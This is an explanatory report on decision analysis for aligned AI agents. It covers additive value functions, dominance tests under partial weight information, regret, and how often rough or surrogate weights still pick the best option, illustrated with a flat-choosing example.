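# How much of a value function an aligned agent needs to act well

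## The question, and the weighted-sum model of value

A value function assigns a number to every possible option, with higher numbers for better options. An option is anything an agent could choose, such as an act, a plan, an answer or a policy. Economists and decision analysts use value functions to describe what a person wants, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them to describe what a machine should pursue. A complete value function ranks all options, including those nobody will ever face. To make one decision, though, an agent only has to choose well from its option set, meaning the options available in that decision. It acts well if it takes the best of them or one nearly as good. People who disagree about many things can therefore still make the same choice, for example when picking a flat from a list of three.

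The difference between the two jobs affects how hard it is to build an aligned AI agent, meaning one that pursues what its user wants. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts a system that learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes with one that learns only the goals the person is pursuing now, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones. The ambitious version needs answers to questions that people are unsure and inconsistent about, including population ethics. The narrow version looks much easier. Christiano concedes that it may fall short once machines are much better than humans at long-term planning. But he thinks it can do more than it first appears to, since a system could also learn goals like keeping its user in effective control.

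In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith addresses the related worry that an AI's values must be "exactly right" because human value may be fragile under extreme optimization. He accepts the worry for systems that optimize very hard for long-term outcomes, but argues that an AI that safely follows instructions can tolerate much more error in its values. Decision analysts, who study how to help people with hard choices, have worked out exactly how much error is tolerable for a simple model of value.

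### Scores, weights and totals

Suppose an assistant has to pick a flat for a client who cares about commute, rent and space, in that order. Each of these is an attribute, one respect in which options are better or worse. A score states how well an option does on one attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1 over a stated range. A weight states how much moving from 0 to 1 on that scale counts in the total, and the weights sum to 1. The additive model, which Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, take as their starting point, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

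V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is the score of option x on attribute i, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. The last column gives the total for each of the three flats on offer, for a client whose weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Flat | Commute | Rent | Space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

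However, the client has supplied only the order of those weights, not the numbers. An order is a partial specification, which means it rules out some value functions but leaves more than one. Weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 also fit the order, and P wins with them too. Dominance tests compare options across all the weights a specification allows, so they can show whether P always wins.

### When a weighted sum is justified

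In a weighted sum, an extra 0.1 on rent adds the same value in a large flat as in a small one. Preferences do not always fit this model. They must satisfy mutual preferential independence, meaning that the tradeoffs a person would make among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. If the client would accept ten more minutes of commuting to save 100 pounds a month in a small flat, she must accept the same exchange in a large one. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that, for three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. With only two attributes, the tradeoffs between them must also meet a further condition.

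*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) uses house-hunting to show how everyday preferences can break the condition. One buyer wants extra space if the house is cheap, because she will have money left for parties. If the house is expensive, the extra space is only more to clean. Another buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but having one makes her care less about the other. This second problem is easy to fix by replacing the two attributes with one, facilities for exercise. Other cases need a different formula. Health economists, for example, multiply years of life by quality of life, because extending life by zero years is worth nothing, however good the health.

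A product can be turned into a sum, provided no factor is zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of options. Smith and Dyer use this to show how an additive model can go wrong. They imagine someone whose value function is quality of life times the square root of years lived times a term for consumption. Her preferences satisfy preferential independence, so a correct additive function exists. But if an analyst asks her for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, she will naturally answer 0.6, while the halfway point on the correct additive scale is about 0.447. A model based on her natural answers may rank options wrongly.

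Most analysts ask about one attribute at a time. This is safe only under a second condition, difference independence, which requires that an improvement on one attribute count for the same amount whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer think analysts often overlook this condition. When it fails, someone's honest answers can produce the wrong numbers for a weighted sum, even if a weighted sum is the right form for her values.

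### What a weight means

If a rent of 1,500 pounds a month scores 0 and a rent of 1,000 pounds scores 1, then P and R cost 1,250 pounds and Q costs 1,100. A weight of 0.3 on rent means that the full 500-pound reduction is worth 30% as much as raising all three scores from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the assistant redraws the rent scale to fit the flats on offer, so that 1,250 pounds scores 0 and 1,100 pounds scores 1. The swing is now only 150 pounds, so the weight on rent must fall in proportion, from 0.3 to 0.09. With weights of 0.5, 0.09 and 0.2, P leads Q by 0.51 to 0.40, the same gap of 0.11 as on the original scale. Scaling the weights up to sum to 1 widens the gap to about 0.14 but doesn't change the order of the flats. If the assistant leaves the weight on rent at 0.3, Q overtakes P by 0.61 to 0.51. Reducing it to 0.09 also puts rent below space, which still has 0.2, so even the client's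 bare order of commute, then rent, then space depends on the ranges. If she had no ranges in mind when she gave that order, the assistant knows less about her preferences than it seems to.

For this reason Morton calls it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is relative to another. Instead, he has a buyer imagine a house at the worst level on every attribute, and a fairy godmother who will raise one attribute at a time to its best level. The buyer ranks the wishes in the order she would make them, then states the value of each as a fraction of the first. Analysts call the results swing weights.

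People who adjust their own weights without help do it badly. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what can go wrong using the example of a buyer choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. She puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. If the analyst stretches the $200 price range over the full 0-to-10 scale and doesn't change the weights, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points against 3.0 for the most expensive, although the most expensive is clearly better on everything except price. Adjusting the weights for the ranges cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins easily.

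Monat also collects experiments that measured the adjustment on an index where 1 is the full correction and 0 is none. A 1993 study found an average of 0.34. A 1995 study found 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit tradeoffs. Monat recommends stretching each scale to span the worst and best levels the person can imagine, then accepting the person's importance ratings as given. The 1995 figures instead support Morton's practice of naming the amounts at stake, though no method reached 1. Monat grants that under-adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged, which suggests that even quite bad weights can lead to the same choice as good ones.

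### Three grades of knowledge

The numbers in a value function carry less information than they appear to. If V ranks the options correctly, so does any increasing transformation of V, such as its square when all the totals are positive. In the terms of *An introduction to conjoint measurement*, such a function defines only an ordinal scale. Requiring V to be a sum removes most of this freedom. Any two additive functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, and fixing the scales at 0 and 1 removes both, which makes the weights unique. But this requires preferences over every combination of commute, rent and space, and many different sets of weights fit the client's preferences over three flats.

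An agent can accordingly know a person's values to three grades:

- **The full value function** ranks any set of flats, including those that come onto the market tomorrow.
- **A ranking of the options** at hand puts P first, Q second and R third. It is enough if another tenant takes P before the client signs.
- **The best option alone** is P. That is enough for signing today.

The value function determines the ranking, and the ranking determines the winner, but the ranking cannot be recovered from the winner, or the function from the ranking. Identifying the winner takes much less information than identifying the whole ranking. Three flats have six possible rankings and three possible winners, while ten flats have 3,628,800 possible rankings and ten possible winners. Which of the three an agent needs depends on the task. In Morton's examples, choosing a site for an airport requires a single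 winner, while ranking applicants for a scholarship requires the whole order.

The grades differed in an experiment by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They split values much as decision analysts do. A "grounding function" measures how far an option promotes each value, which corresponds to the scores, and a person's "value system" weights those measurements. The researchers simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, each with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and used an algorithm to infer the weights from the drivers' behavior.

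One driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The algorithm estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 on average. These estimates were well off, but they led to the same routes from every starting point, apart from ties. For random pairs of trips, the learned function matched the driver's preference 95 percent of the time. The errors didn't change the routes because road segments that save fuel tend to save time too, so weight could shift from efficiency to sustainability without making a different route best.

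The conditions were favorable because the drivers followed a weighted sum exactly and the algorithm worked from their complete policies instead of a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to real data. They also note that a linear sum cannot represent the preferences of a driver who favors speed in general but sustainability in densely populated areas.

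### Acting well as low regret

Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. With the weights in the table, choosing P has no regret, choosing Q has a regret of 0.11, and choosing R has a regret of 0.23. In the rest of this report, an agent acts well when its regret is low.

Another standard, which sounds stricter than expected regret, is how often the agent picks the best option. The two standards can give different results because a count of mistakes ignores their size. Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent picks option i, and Δᵢ the gap in value between option i and the best. The chance of a mistake is the sum of pᵢ over all the options that are not best, and expected regret is the sum of pᵢΔᵢ over the same options. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) defines this second quantity as simple regret, for problems in which an agent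 must find the best of several options in a limited number of trials.

An assistant that errs in 30 percent of its choices but loses only 0.02 each time has an expected regret of 0.006. One that errs in 2 percent and loses 0.5 each time has an expected regret of 0.010, so the first serves its client better even though it is wrong fifteen times as often. When all values lie between 0 and 1, expected regret cannot exceed the chance of a mistake, so an agent that is almost always right also loses little. But an agent that loses little can still be wrong often if the options it confuses are nearly tied. Choosing Q over P loses 0.037 if the client's weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and 0.275 if they are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

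The choice of standard affects how much an agent has to learn. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers online firms that test versions of a web page on their users. Ten button colors, five payment flows, six pop-ups and four layouts make 1,200 versions of a checkout page, and there are too few users to measure each version well. The design is meant to achieve low simple regret in the version the firm finally adopts, not to estimate every effect precisely. Telling the best version from a close second would require a great many users for almost no gain.

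A ranking is enough to pick the best option, but low regret also depends on the differences between values, which can change even when the ranking stays the same. For example, squaring every total in the table keeps the order P, Q, R but raises Q's regret from 48 to 53 percent of R's. Some economists doubt that such differences mean anything. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that he would ask "what it meant" if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences.

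One answer is to measure the loss in money. If each pound of rent counts equally, the 0.11 that the client loses with Q is worth about 183 pounds a month to her. This assumption is restrictive, as Smith and Dyer acknowledge, because a person's willingness to pay often rises with income. If the agent finds the best flat, the choice of scale doesn't matter, because its regret is zero on every scale.

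## When partial knowledge of the weights settles a choice

A dominance test can prove that flat P wins under every set of weights that fits the client's ranking of commute first, then rent, then space. Infinitely many sets fit, so trying them one at a time could never prove this. The test works because most of what people say about weights has a simple geometric form.

### What a statement about weights rules out

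Salo and Hämäläinen list five kinds of statement that limit the weights without fixing their exact values. In these examples, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on commute, rent and space, and w₄ is the weight on quiet, a criterion another client might add.

| Kind of statement | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Commute counts at least as much as rent | w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 |
| Strict difference | Commute's weight exceeds rent's by at least 0.1 | w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.1 |
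| Ratio bound | Commute counts at least twice as much as rent | w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0 |
| Interval | Rent's weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 ≤ w₂ ≤ 0.4 |
| Ranking of differences | Commute exceeds rent by at least as much as space exceeds quiet | w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄ ≥ 0 |

Each constraint is linear, meaning that it compares a sum of fixed multiples of the weights with a constant. The feasible weights are the weight vectors that satisfy every statement the person has made. With three attributes, all possible weight vectors form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one attribute. A linear constraint cuts the triangle along a straight line and discards one side, so several cuts leave a polygon. With more attributes, the feasible weights form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces, a finite number of corners and no dents. The client's order keeps one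 sixth of the triangle, because the six possible orders of three attributes divide it equally.

Sometimes no set of weights fits everything a client has said. Suppose she says that commute counts at least twice as much as rent, that rent counts at least as much as space, and that space has a weight of at least 0.3. The weights would then add up to at least 1.2, but they must add up to 1. An analyst can ask her to withdraw a statement, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that this may undermine her trust in the rest. Alternatively, the analyst can show her which answers are still possible before she gives each one. After her first two statements, the weight on space can be at most 0.25.

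A few natural statements about the weights produce a feasible set that isn't convex. Suppose someone says that the most important attribute is either commute or rent. With weights listed in the order commute, rent, space, the feasible set includes (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) but not the point halfway between them, where space has the largest weight. An analyst can still split the set into one piece where commute comes first and another where rent does, and test each separately.

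### The corner test

Option a dominates option b if a is at least as good under all feasible weights and better under some. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' scores on attribute i, the gap between their totals is

V(a) − V(b) = w·(a − b) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If the smallest value this gap takes over the feasible weights is zero or more, a is never worse than b. Every feasible weight vector is an average of the corners in some proportions, and because the gap is linear, its value there is the same average of its values at the corners. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so checking the corners is enough to find the smallest gap.

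When the order of the weights is known, the set of possible weights has only as many corners as there are attributes. For the client, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Her weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, are 0.2 of the first corner, 0.2 of the second and 0.6 of the third added together.

| Flat | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
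| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.567 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.533 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.533 |

P has the highest total at all three corners, so it is the best flat under every set of weights in that order. The assistant can sign for it without asking for any numbers. In this case the order also ranks the other two flats, because Q beats R at two corners and ties at the third.

Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions for ranking a pair of options in this way and applied them to materials for containing nuclear waste. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) gives a short proof of the result for ranked weights, which it credits to Kirkwood and Sarin. The test for ranked weights adds up each option's scores in order of importance and compares the running totals. P's totals are 0.9,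 1.4 and 1.7, and Q's are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.6. P's total is never lower, so P dominates. If it had been lower at any step, some set of weights in the right order would have favored Q. Baucells and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee whose members disagree about the weights but agree on their order. If one candidate passes the test against all the others, the committee does not need to settle its disagreement.

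P would still win if the flat-hunting client had said only that commute matters most. The feasible weights would then have one more corner, (1/2, 0, 1/2), where P scores 0.60, R 0.55 and Q 0.40. A client with the reverse order, space first and commute last, would have to say more, because R wins easily when all the weight is on space but P wins when the weights are equal. It would be enough to add that space counts at least twice as much as commute, since R beats P whenever the weight on space is more than 7/6 of the weight on commute.

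With no information about the weights, the corners are those of the whole triangle, and checking for dominance means comparing the options attribute by attribute. P is best on commute, Q on rent and R on space, so none dominates another. On a longer list, this comparison can still remove many options. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, imagine a holiday planner for someone in Wisconsin who wants a winter trip with warmth, good diving, a short journey and a low price. The planner can discard many trips before asking how much extra travel that person would accept for better diving.

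Salo and Hämäläinen point out that further statements cannot overturn a dominance result. They only remove feasible weights, so an option that was never worse before is still never worse over the weights that remain. The result does depend on the scores. If a score is uncertain, the assistant can rerun the test with P at the low end of its range and its rivals at the high end. P's commute score could fall from 0.9 to just above 0.8 and P would still beat Q at every corner.

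The corner test also depends on value being a weighted sum of the scores. Ha and Haddawy give a case where outcomes are uncertain and value is the product of two scores. One plan gives an even chance of scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Another gives a quarter chance of each of these and a half chance of (1/3, 1/3). The first plan has the higher expected score on both attributes, 1/2 against 5/12, but its product is always zero, while the second plan's expected product is 1/18. This reversal is impossible with a weighted sum, and the corner test then works on expected scores as it does on certain ones.

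### Undominated options that are never best

Suppose a fourth flat, S, scores 0.5 on commute, 0.55 on rent and 0.45 on space, and the assistant knows nothing about the weights. None of the other flats dominates S, since each is worse than S on at least one attribute. But S is not the best flat, whatever the weights. P, Q and R average 0.533 on commute, 0.6 on rent and 0.5 on space, all higher than S's scores. S's total is therefore below the average of the other three totals, so at least one of the three must beat it.

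An option is potentially optimal if it is best under some feasible weights. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, treated this as a separate question from dominance. The two can have different answers, as with S, which no single option dominates but which is not potentially optimal. The averaging argument that rules out S applies generally. According to *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997), whenever an option is not potentially optimal, some mixture of options dominates it. An analyst can find the mixture by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints.

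The method involves two problems with the same answer. One is to find the weights under which S comes closest to the best flat, and the other is to find the mixture of flats with the largest guaranteed lead over S. Both give 0.045, so the client's regret from choosing S is at least 0.045 whatever her weights are. She can't rent the mixture, which is a third of each of three flats, but it still proves that S is not the best flat. S may still be a sensible compromise if the weights stay unknown, because its largest possible regret, 0.45, is the lowest of the four flats.

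The same distinction arises when someone is unsure of probabilities, which, like weights, are never negative and sum to 1. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) discusses both versions. "Maximality" keeps the options that no other option beats under all the candidate probabilities, and "E-admissibility" keeps the options that are best under at least one of them.

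An agent that has to make only one choice can use either test to tell whether it can stop asking questions. If only one option is undominated, or only one is potentially optimal, that option is best under all feasible weights. The tests can differ when several options remain, because the list of potentially optimal options can be shorter than the list of undominated ones.

### Counting regions instead of measuring weights

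The triangle of weights also shows how much we need to know about the weights to make a choice. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves several results that specialists had long used without a general proof. For each option, the weights under which it is best form a single region without dents. Together these regions cover all the weights, and two can overlap only along a shared face. An option like S, which is undominated but never best, has an empty region. In the flat example, P's region covers about 40 percent of the triangle, R's covers 37 percent, and Q's covers the rest.

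A partial specification settles a choice exactly when all the feasible weights lie within one region. The client's order settles hers because her sixth of the triangle lies entirely within P's region, so her exact position in that sixth doesn't affect the choice.

Since m options create at most m regions, identifying the right one takes about log₂(m) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two answers are enough for three flats and ten are enough for a thousand, however many attributes the flats have. Writing down ten weights to the nearest 0.01 takes about 42 bits, because there are about 4.3 trillion possible sets of weights.

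This count assumes ideal questions, and real ones are less efficient. To halve a list of a thousand flats with one answer, the assistant might have to ask whether the best flat is among a certain five hundred, which the client can't answer unless she already knows her choice. She can say whether commute matters more than rent, but that question divides the triangle along a line that may cross many regions, so part of most regions may remain after she answers. But if one region contains nearly all the weights a person is likely to have, a single question, or none, may be enough.

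The saving also shrinks as the number of options grows. If a plan has twenty steps with ten possibilities at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and identifying one takes 66 bits. Stating the ten weights to two decimal places would take fewer bits.

### Attributes that cancel

P and Q both score 0.3 on space. In the gap between them, the weight on space is multiplied by zero and disappears:

V(P) − V(Q) = 0.4w₁ − 0.3w₂

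P is better whenever the weight on commute is more than three quarters of the weight on rent. If these were the only two flats, the assistant would not need to know how much the client cares about space, or even have space on its list of attributes. The same holds for any attribute on which all the options tie, such as having a roof.

Cancellation follows from preferential independence, even when the value function isn't a weighted sum, because the level at which the options tie then doesn't affect the person's preferences among them. Morton's house-hunter, who wants extra space only if the house is cheap, violates this condition. When all the houses on her list cost the same, she would choose the larger one if they are cheap and the smaller one if they are expensive, so her agent needs to know the price, though it doesn't need a weight on price.

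An attribute has little effect on a choice when the options score nearly the same on it. If two flats differ by 0.02 on quiet, and quiet has a weight of at most 0.2, then leaving it out changes the gap between their total scores by at most 0.004. An agent that aims for low regret can ignore such an attribute even when it can't prove which flat is better. It would have to consider quiet again if a new option, such as a flat above a nightclub, scored very differently on it.

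### How the methods developed, and how often they suffice

The early methods differed mainly in the judgments they required from people. Kirkwood and Sarin started from statements about the weights. In the same year, Weber's *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985) proposed HOPIE, which finds the utility functions consistent with people's judgments of whole hypothetical options. Hazen then extended the analysis from sums to products and applied it to a well-known study of where to build a nuclear facility. The review in *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) lists Hazen's paper and Weber's *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987) among the early works that used mathematical programming to establish dominance.

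Salo and Hämäläinen's PAIRS method, introduced in *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (1992), makes the dominance test interactive. A person gives ranges for the relative importance of attributes, and after each statement the method recomputes which options dominate others and shows her what her earlier answers imply. Their later PRIME method, from *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (2001), adds rules for recommending an option when several remain undominated.

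More recent work has simplified the computation. An interval on each weight can create a great many corners, so analysts usually search them with a linear program. *Approximate weighting method for multiattribute decision problems with imprecise parameters* (Ahn, 2017) finds the corners directly for several common kinds of statement. *Solving multi-attribute decision making problems with incomplete weights* (Ahn, 2024) starts from the dual of the linear program and derives a formula for the solution when the weights are ranked. Inspecting that solution is often enough to identify the preferred option.

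According to the 2016 review, however, it is often hard to establish that one option dominates the rest. Baucells and colleagues studied dominance for attributes that an option either has or lacks, such as a candidate's knowledge of a language. Suppose there are two options and ten such attributes, each present independently with probability one half. Without any information about the weights, one option dominates only if it is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which happens in just 11 percent of cases. When the order of the weights is known, one option dominates in 67 percent of cases.

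Ties account for much of that success, since two options agree on a yes-or-no attribute half the time. If the scores instead vary continuously and independently, with the same distribution on every attribute, exact ties vanish. For two options with ten attributes, the share of choices settled then falls to 0.2 percent when comparing them attribute by attribute, and to 35 percent when knowing only the order of the weights.

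Correlation between attributes also affects how often knowing the order of the weights settles a choice. Baucells and colleagues found that when options that are good in one respect strongly tend to be good in others, the order is almost always enough to identify a best option, even among ten. Flats tend to show the opposite pattern, because a large flat with a short commute usually has a high rent. The order is therefore likely to settle fewer choices between flats than it would if their scores were independent.

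## How often rough weights pick the best option

When the order of the weights doesn't determine the best option, an agent can guess the weights and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the client who ranks commute first, rent second and space third has to choose between two other flats, T and U. T scores 0.9 on commute and 0.2 on both rent and space, while U scores 0.5 on commute, 0.8 on rent and 0.5 on space. T wins if commute has all the weight, and U wins if the three weights are equal, so her ranking alone doesn't determine which flat is better.

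Decision analysts have proposed several formulas for turning a ranking of criteria by importance into numerical weights. They call these surrogate weights because the numbers stand in for weights the person hasn't given. The best formula depends on people's real weights, and the choice of formula matters more for some sets of options than for others.

### From an order to numbers

Each formula gives points to the attribute in position i of n, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. The last two columns give the totals for T and U.

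| Formula | Points for attribute i | Weights for three attributes | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.600 |
| Rank sum | n + 1 − i | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | 0.565 | 0.591 |
| Rank order centroid | 1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.628 | 0.583 |

Equal weights don't depend on the order, and rank sum weights fall in equal steps. Stillwell and Edwards (1979) tested both in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, along with rank reciprocal weights, which are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In 2014, Danielson and Ekenberg proposed the sum reciprocal formula, which combines the rank sum and rank reciprocal formulas.

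The points in the centroid formula always add up to n, so dividing by n gives the weights wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n). These weights are the average of the corners of the feasible weights. The client's corners were (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which average to (0.611, 0.278, 0.111). If all weights that fit her ranking are equally likely, this is also the average of all the weights she might have. An option's total is linear in the weights, so its total under the centroid weights is then its expected total. On that assumption, T is the right choice because it has the lower expected regret.

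If her real weights are likely to be more even than that, U may be the better guess. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that centroid weights tend to favor the attribute ranked first. With ten attributes, they give the first 29 times as much weight as the last, while rank sum and sum reciprocal weights give it ten times as much.

### Simulated decisions

In 1996, Barron and Barrett established the usual procedure for testing these formulas, and *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) describes it. A computer draws random weights to stand for a person's true weights, and random scores for several options. Each formula receives only the order of the true weights and produces surrogate weights from it. The computer records a hit if the same option wins under both sets of weights. The hit rate is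 the share of rounds that produce a hit, measured over many thousands of rounds.

Barron and Barrett's *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) called all three formulas it tested "surprisingly efficacious" and found centroid weights the most accurate. But Danielson and Ekenberg explain that the result depends on how the computer draws the true weights. One method assumes the person divides 100 points among the attributes, with every division equally likely. Another has her rate each attribute separately from 0 to 100, and then scales the ratings to sum to 1.

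Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) ran both versions in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, simulating a million decisions in each setting. The table gives hit rates in percent.

| Attributes and options | Source of true weights | Centroid | Sum reciprocal | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Shared points | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| 3 and 3 | Separate ratings | 87 | 89 | 89 |
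| 6 and 6 | Shared points | 85 | 83 | 80 |
| 6 and 6 | Separate ratings | 80 | 85 | 87 |
| 9 and 9 | Shared points | 84 | 81 | 76 |
| 9 and 9 | Separate ratings | 76 | 83 | 87 |

A random pick among nine options would be right 11 percent of the time, so even the worst of these formulas does well. Centroid weights pick the best option most often when simulated people divide points among the attributes, and rank sum weights do so when they rate each attribute separately. This follows almost directly from how the test generates weights, because each formula does best with simulated people whose average weights it reproduces. Lakmayer and Danielson sorted a million simulated sets of three weights from largest to smallest and averaged them. Dividing points gave 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which are the centroid weights, and separate ratings gave 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15, which are close to the rank sum weights.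 Danielson and Ekenberg point out that nobody knows which method describes real people, and they prefer the sum reciprocal formula because its hit rate changes least between the two.

Equal weights do much worse. Lakmayer and Danielson's figures for them come from a separate batch, in which the true weights were usually further apart. With shared points, equal weights picked the best of three options 66 percent of the time and the best of nine 47 percent of the time. Sum reciprocal weights did so 86 and 76 percent of the time in the same batch. Choosing by the top-ranked attribute alone picked the best option 87 percent of the time with three attributes but 46 percent with nine.

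Hit rates fall as the number of options grows. In Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations with three attributes and shared points, centroid weights found the best of three options 90 percent of the time and the best of fifteen 79 percent of the time. A longer list has more near ties at the top, so some of the extra misses pick an option almost as good as the best. Barron and Barrett also measured the average value lost, and Danielson and Ekenberg report that this loss tracked the hit rate closely when they compared formulas.

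Danielson and Ekenberg also let the simulated person go beyond ranking the attributes and say whether each was as important as the next, or slightly, clearly or much more important. With six attributes and six options, this raised the hit rate of sum reciprocal weights from 84 to 89 percent, averaged over the two ways of drawing weights.

In all these tests, the simulated person knows the order of her weights perfectly. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) added random errors to the judgments and compared equal weights, two formulas based on order, and ratio weights, for which a person states how many times more one attribute counts than another. Ratio weights led to better decisions than order alone when the errors were small or moderate, and did about as well when the errors were large. Both were substantially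 better than equal weights in every case. Jia and colleagues concluded that asking for ratios is usually worth the effort. But if a user can only guess at the ratios, an agent may learn nothing useful from them beyond the order.

### Weights that people gave in real studies

Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real studies. They used four measures of closeness, including straight-line distance. Sum reciprocal weights came closest on average by all four. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before did just as well on three of them, and rank sum weights generally came next. Centroid weights, which did best in Barron and Barrett's simulations, did relatively poorly.

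This suggests that the weights people report are more even than the shared-points method assumes. For three attributes, the 0.716 formula gives weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which are more even than those from any of the order-based formulas in the table above. With these weights, the client would choose U.

Burk and Nehring's evidence is better than a simulation for learning what weights people report, but it doesn't directly measure how good the resulting choices are. Two sets of weights can be far apart and still pick the same option, as they did in the simulation of Shanghai drivers. Elicited weights also contain errors, including those Monat describes, which come from failing to adjust for ranges, so the formula closest to people's answers may not be the closest to what they want. Sum reciprocal weights are still the safest default because they do well against real answers and under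 both ways of simulating them.

### Why rough weights do so well

The idea that weights hardly matter came from research on prediction. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that equal weights, and even random ones, did almost as well as the best possible weights in tasks such as graduate admissions and psychiatric diagnosis. Howard Wainer's verdict on the choice of weights was "it don't make no nevermind" (quoted in McClelland, 1978, *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*). He gave a general argument in 1976 that equal weights lose little accuracy if the attributes are positively correlated and each one points the right way, so that more is better.

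To see why, compare true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with equal weights. Suppose the scores are standardized, so that every attribute has the same spread across the options, and every pair of attributes has the same correlation r. If s is the sum of the squared true weights, the correlation between the true totals and the equal-weight totals is

ρ = √[ ((1 + (n − 1)r)/n) / (s + r(1 − s)) ]

Here n is 3 and s is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. With uncorrelated attributes, ρ is the square root of 0.333/0.46, or 0.85. The table also gives the correlation for rank sum weights. Its last column shows how often equal weights rank two random options correctly if scores are normally distributed.

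| Correlation between attributes | Equal weights | Rank sum weights | Pairs that equal weights order correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 82% |
| −0.4 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 68% |

When attributes are positively correlated, moving weight from commute to space changes the totals little, because the flats with short commutes are mostly the large ones too. When the correlation is negative, the same move raises the totals of large flats and lowers those of flats with short commutes. At −0.5, the lowest correlation that every pair of three attributes can share, each option's standardized scores add up to the same number, so all the options tie under equal weights.

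Rank sum weights do much better because they give more weight to what matters more. At a correlation of −0.4, knowing the order of the weights raises the correlation between the totals from 0.52 to 0.98, so exact weights can add very little.

If scores are normally distributed, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated total gets, on average, a fraction ρ of the improvement over a random pick that it would have gotten with the true weights. Equal weights therefore lose 4 percent of the possible gain when the attributes correlate at 0.5, 15 percent when they are uncorrelated and 48 percent when they correlate at −0.4. A longer list of options lowers the hit rate but doesn't change the share of the possible gain that the agent achieves.

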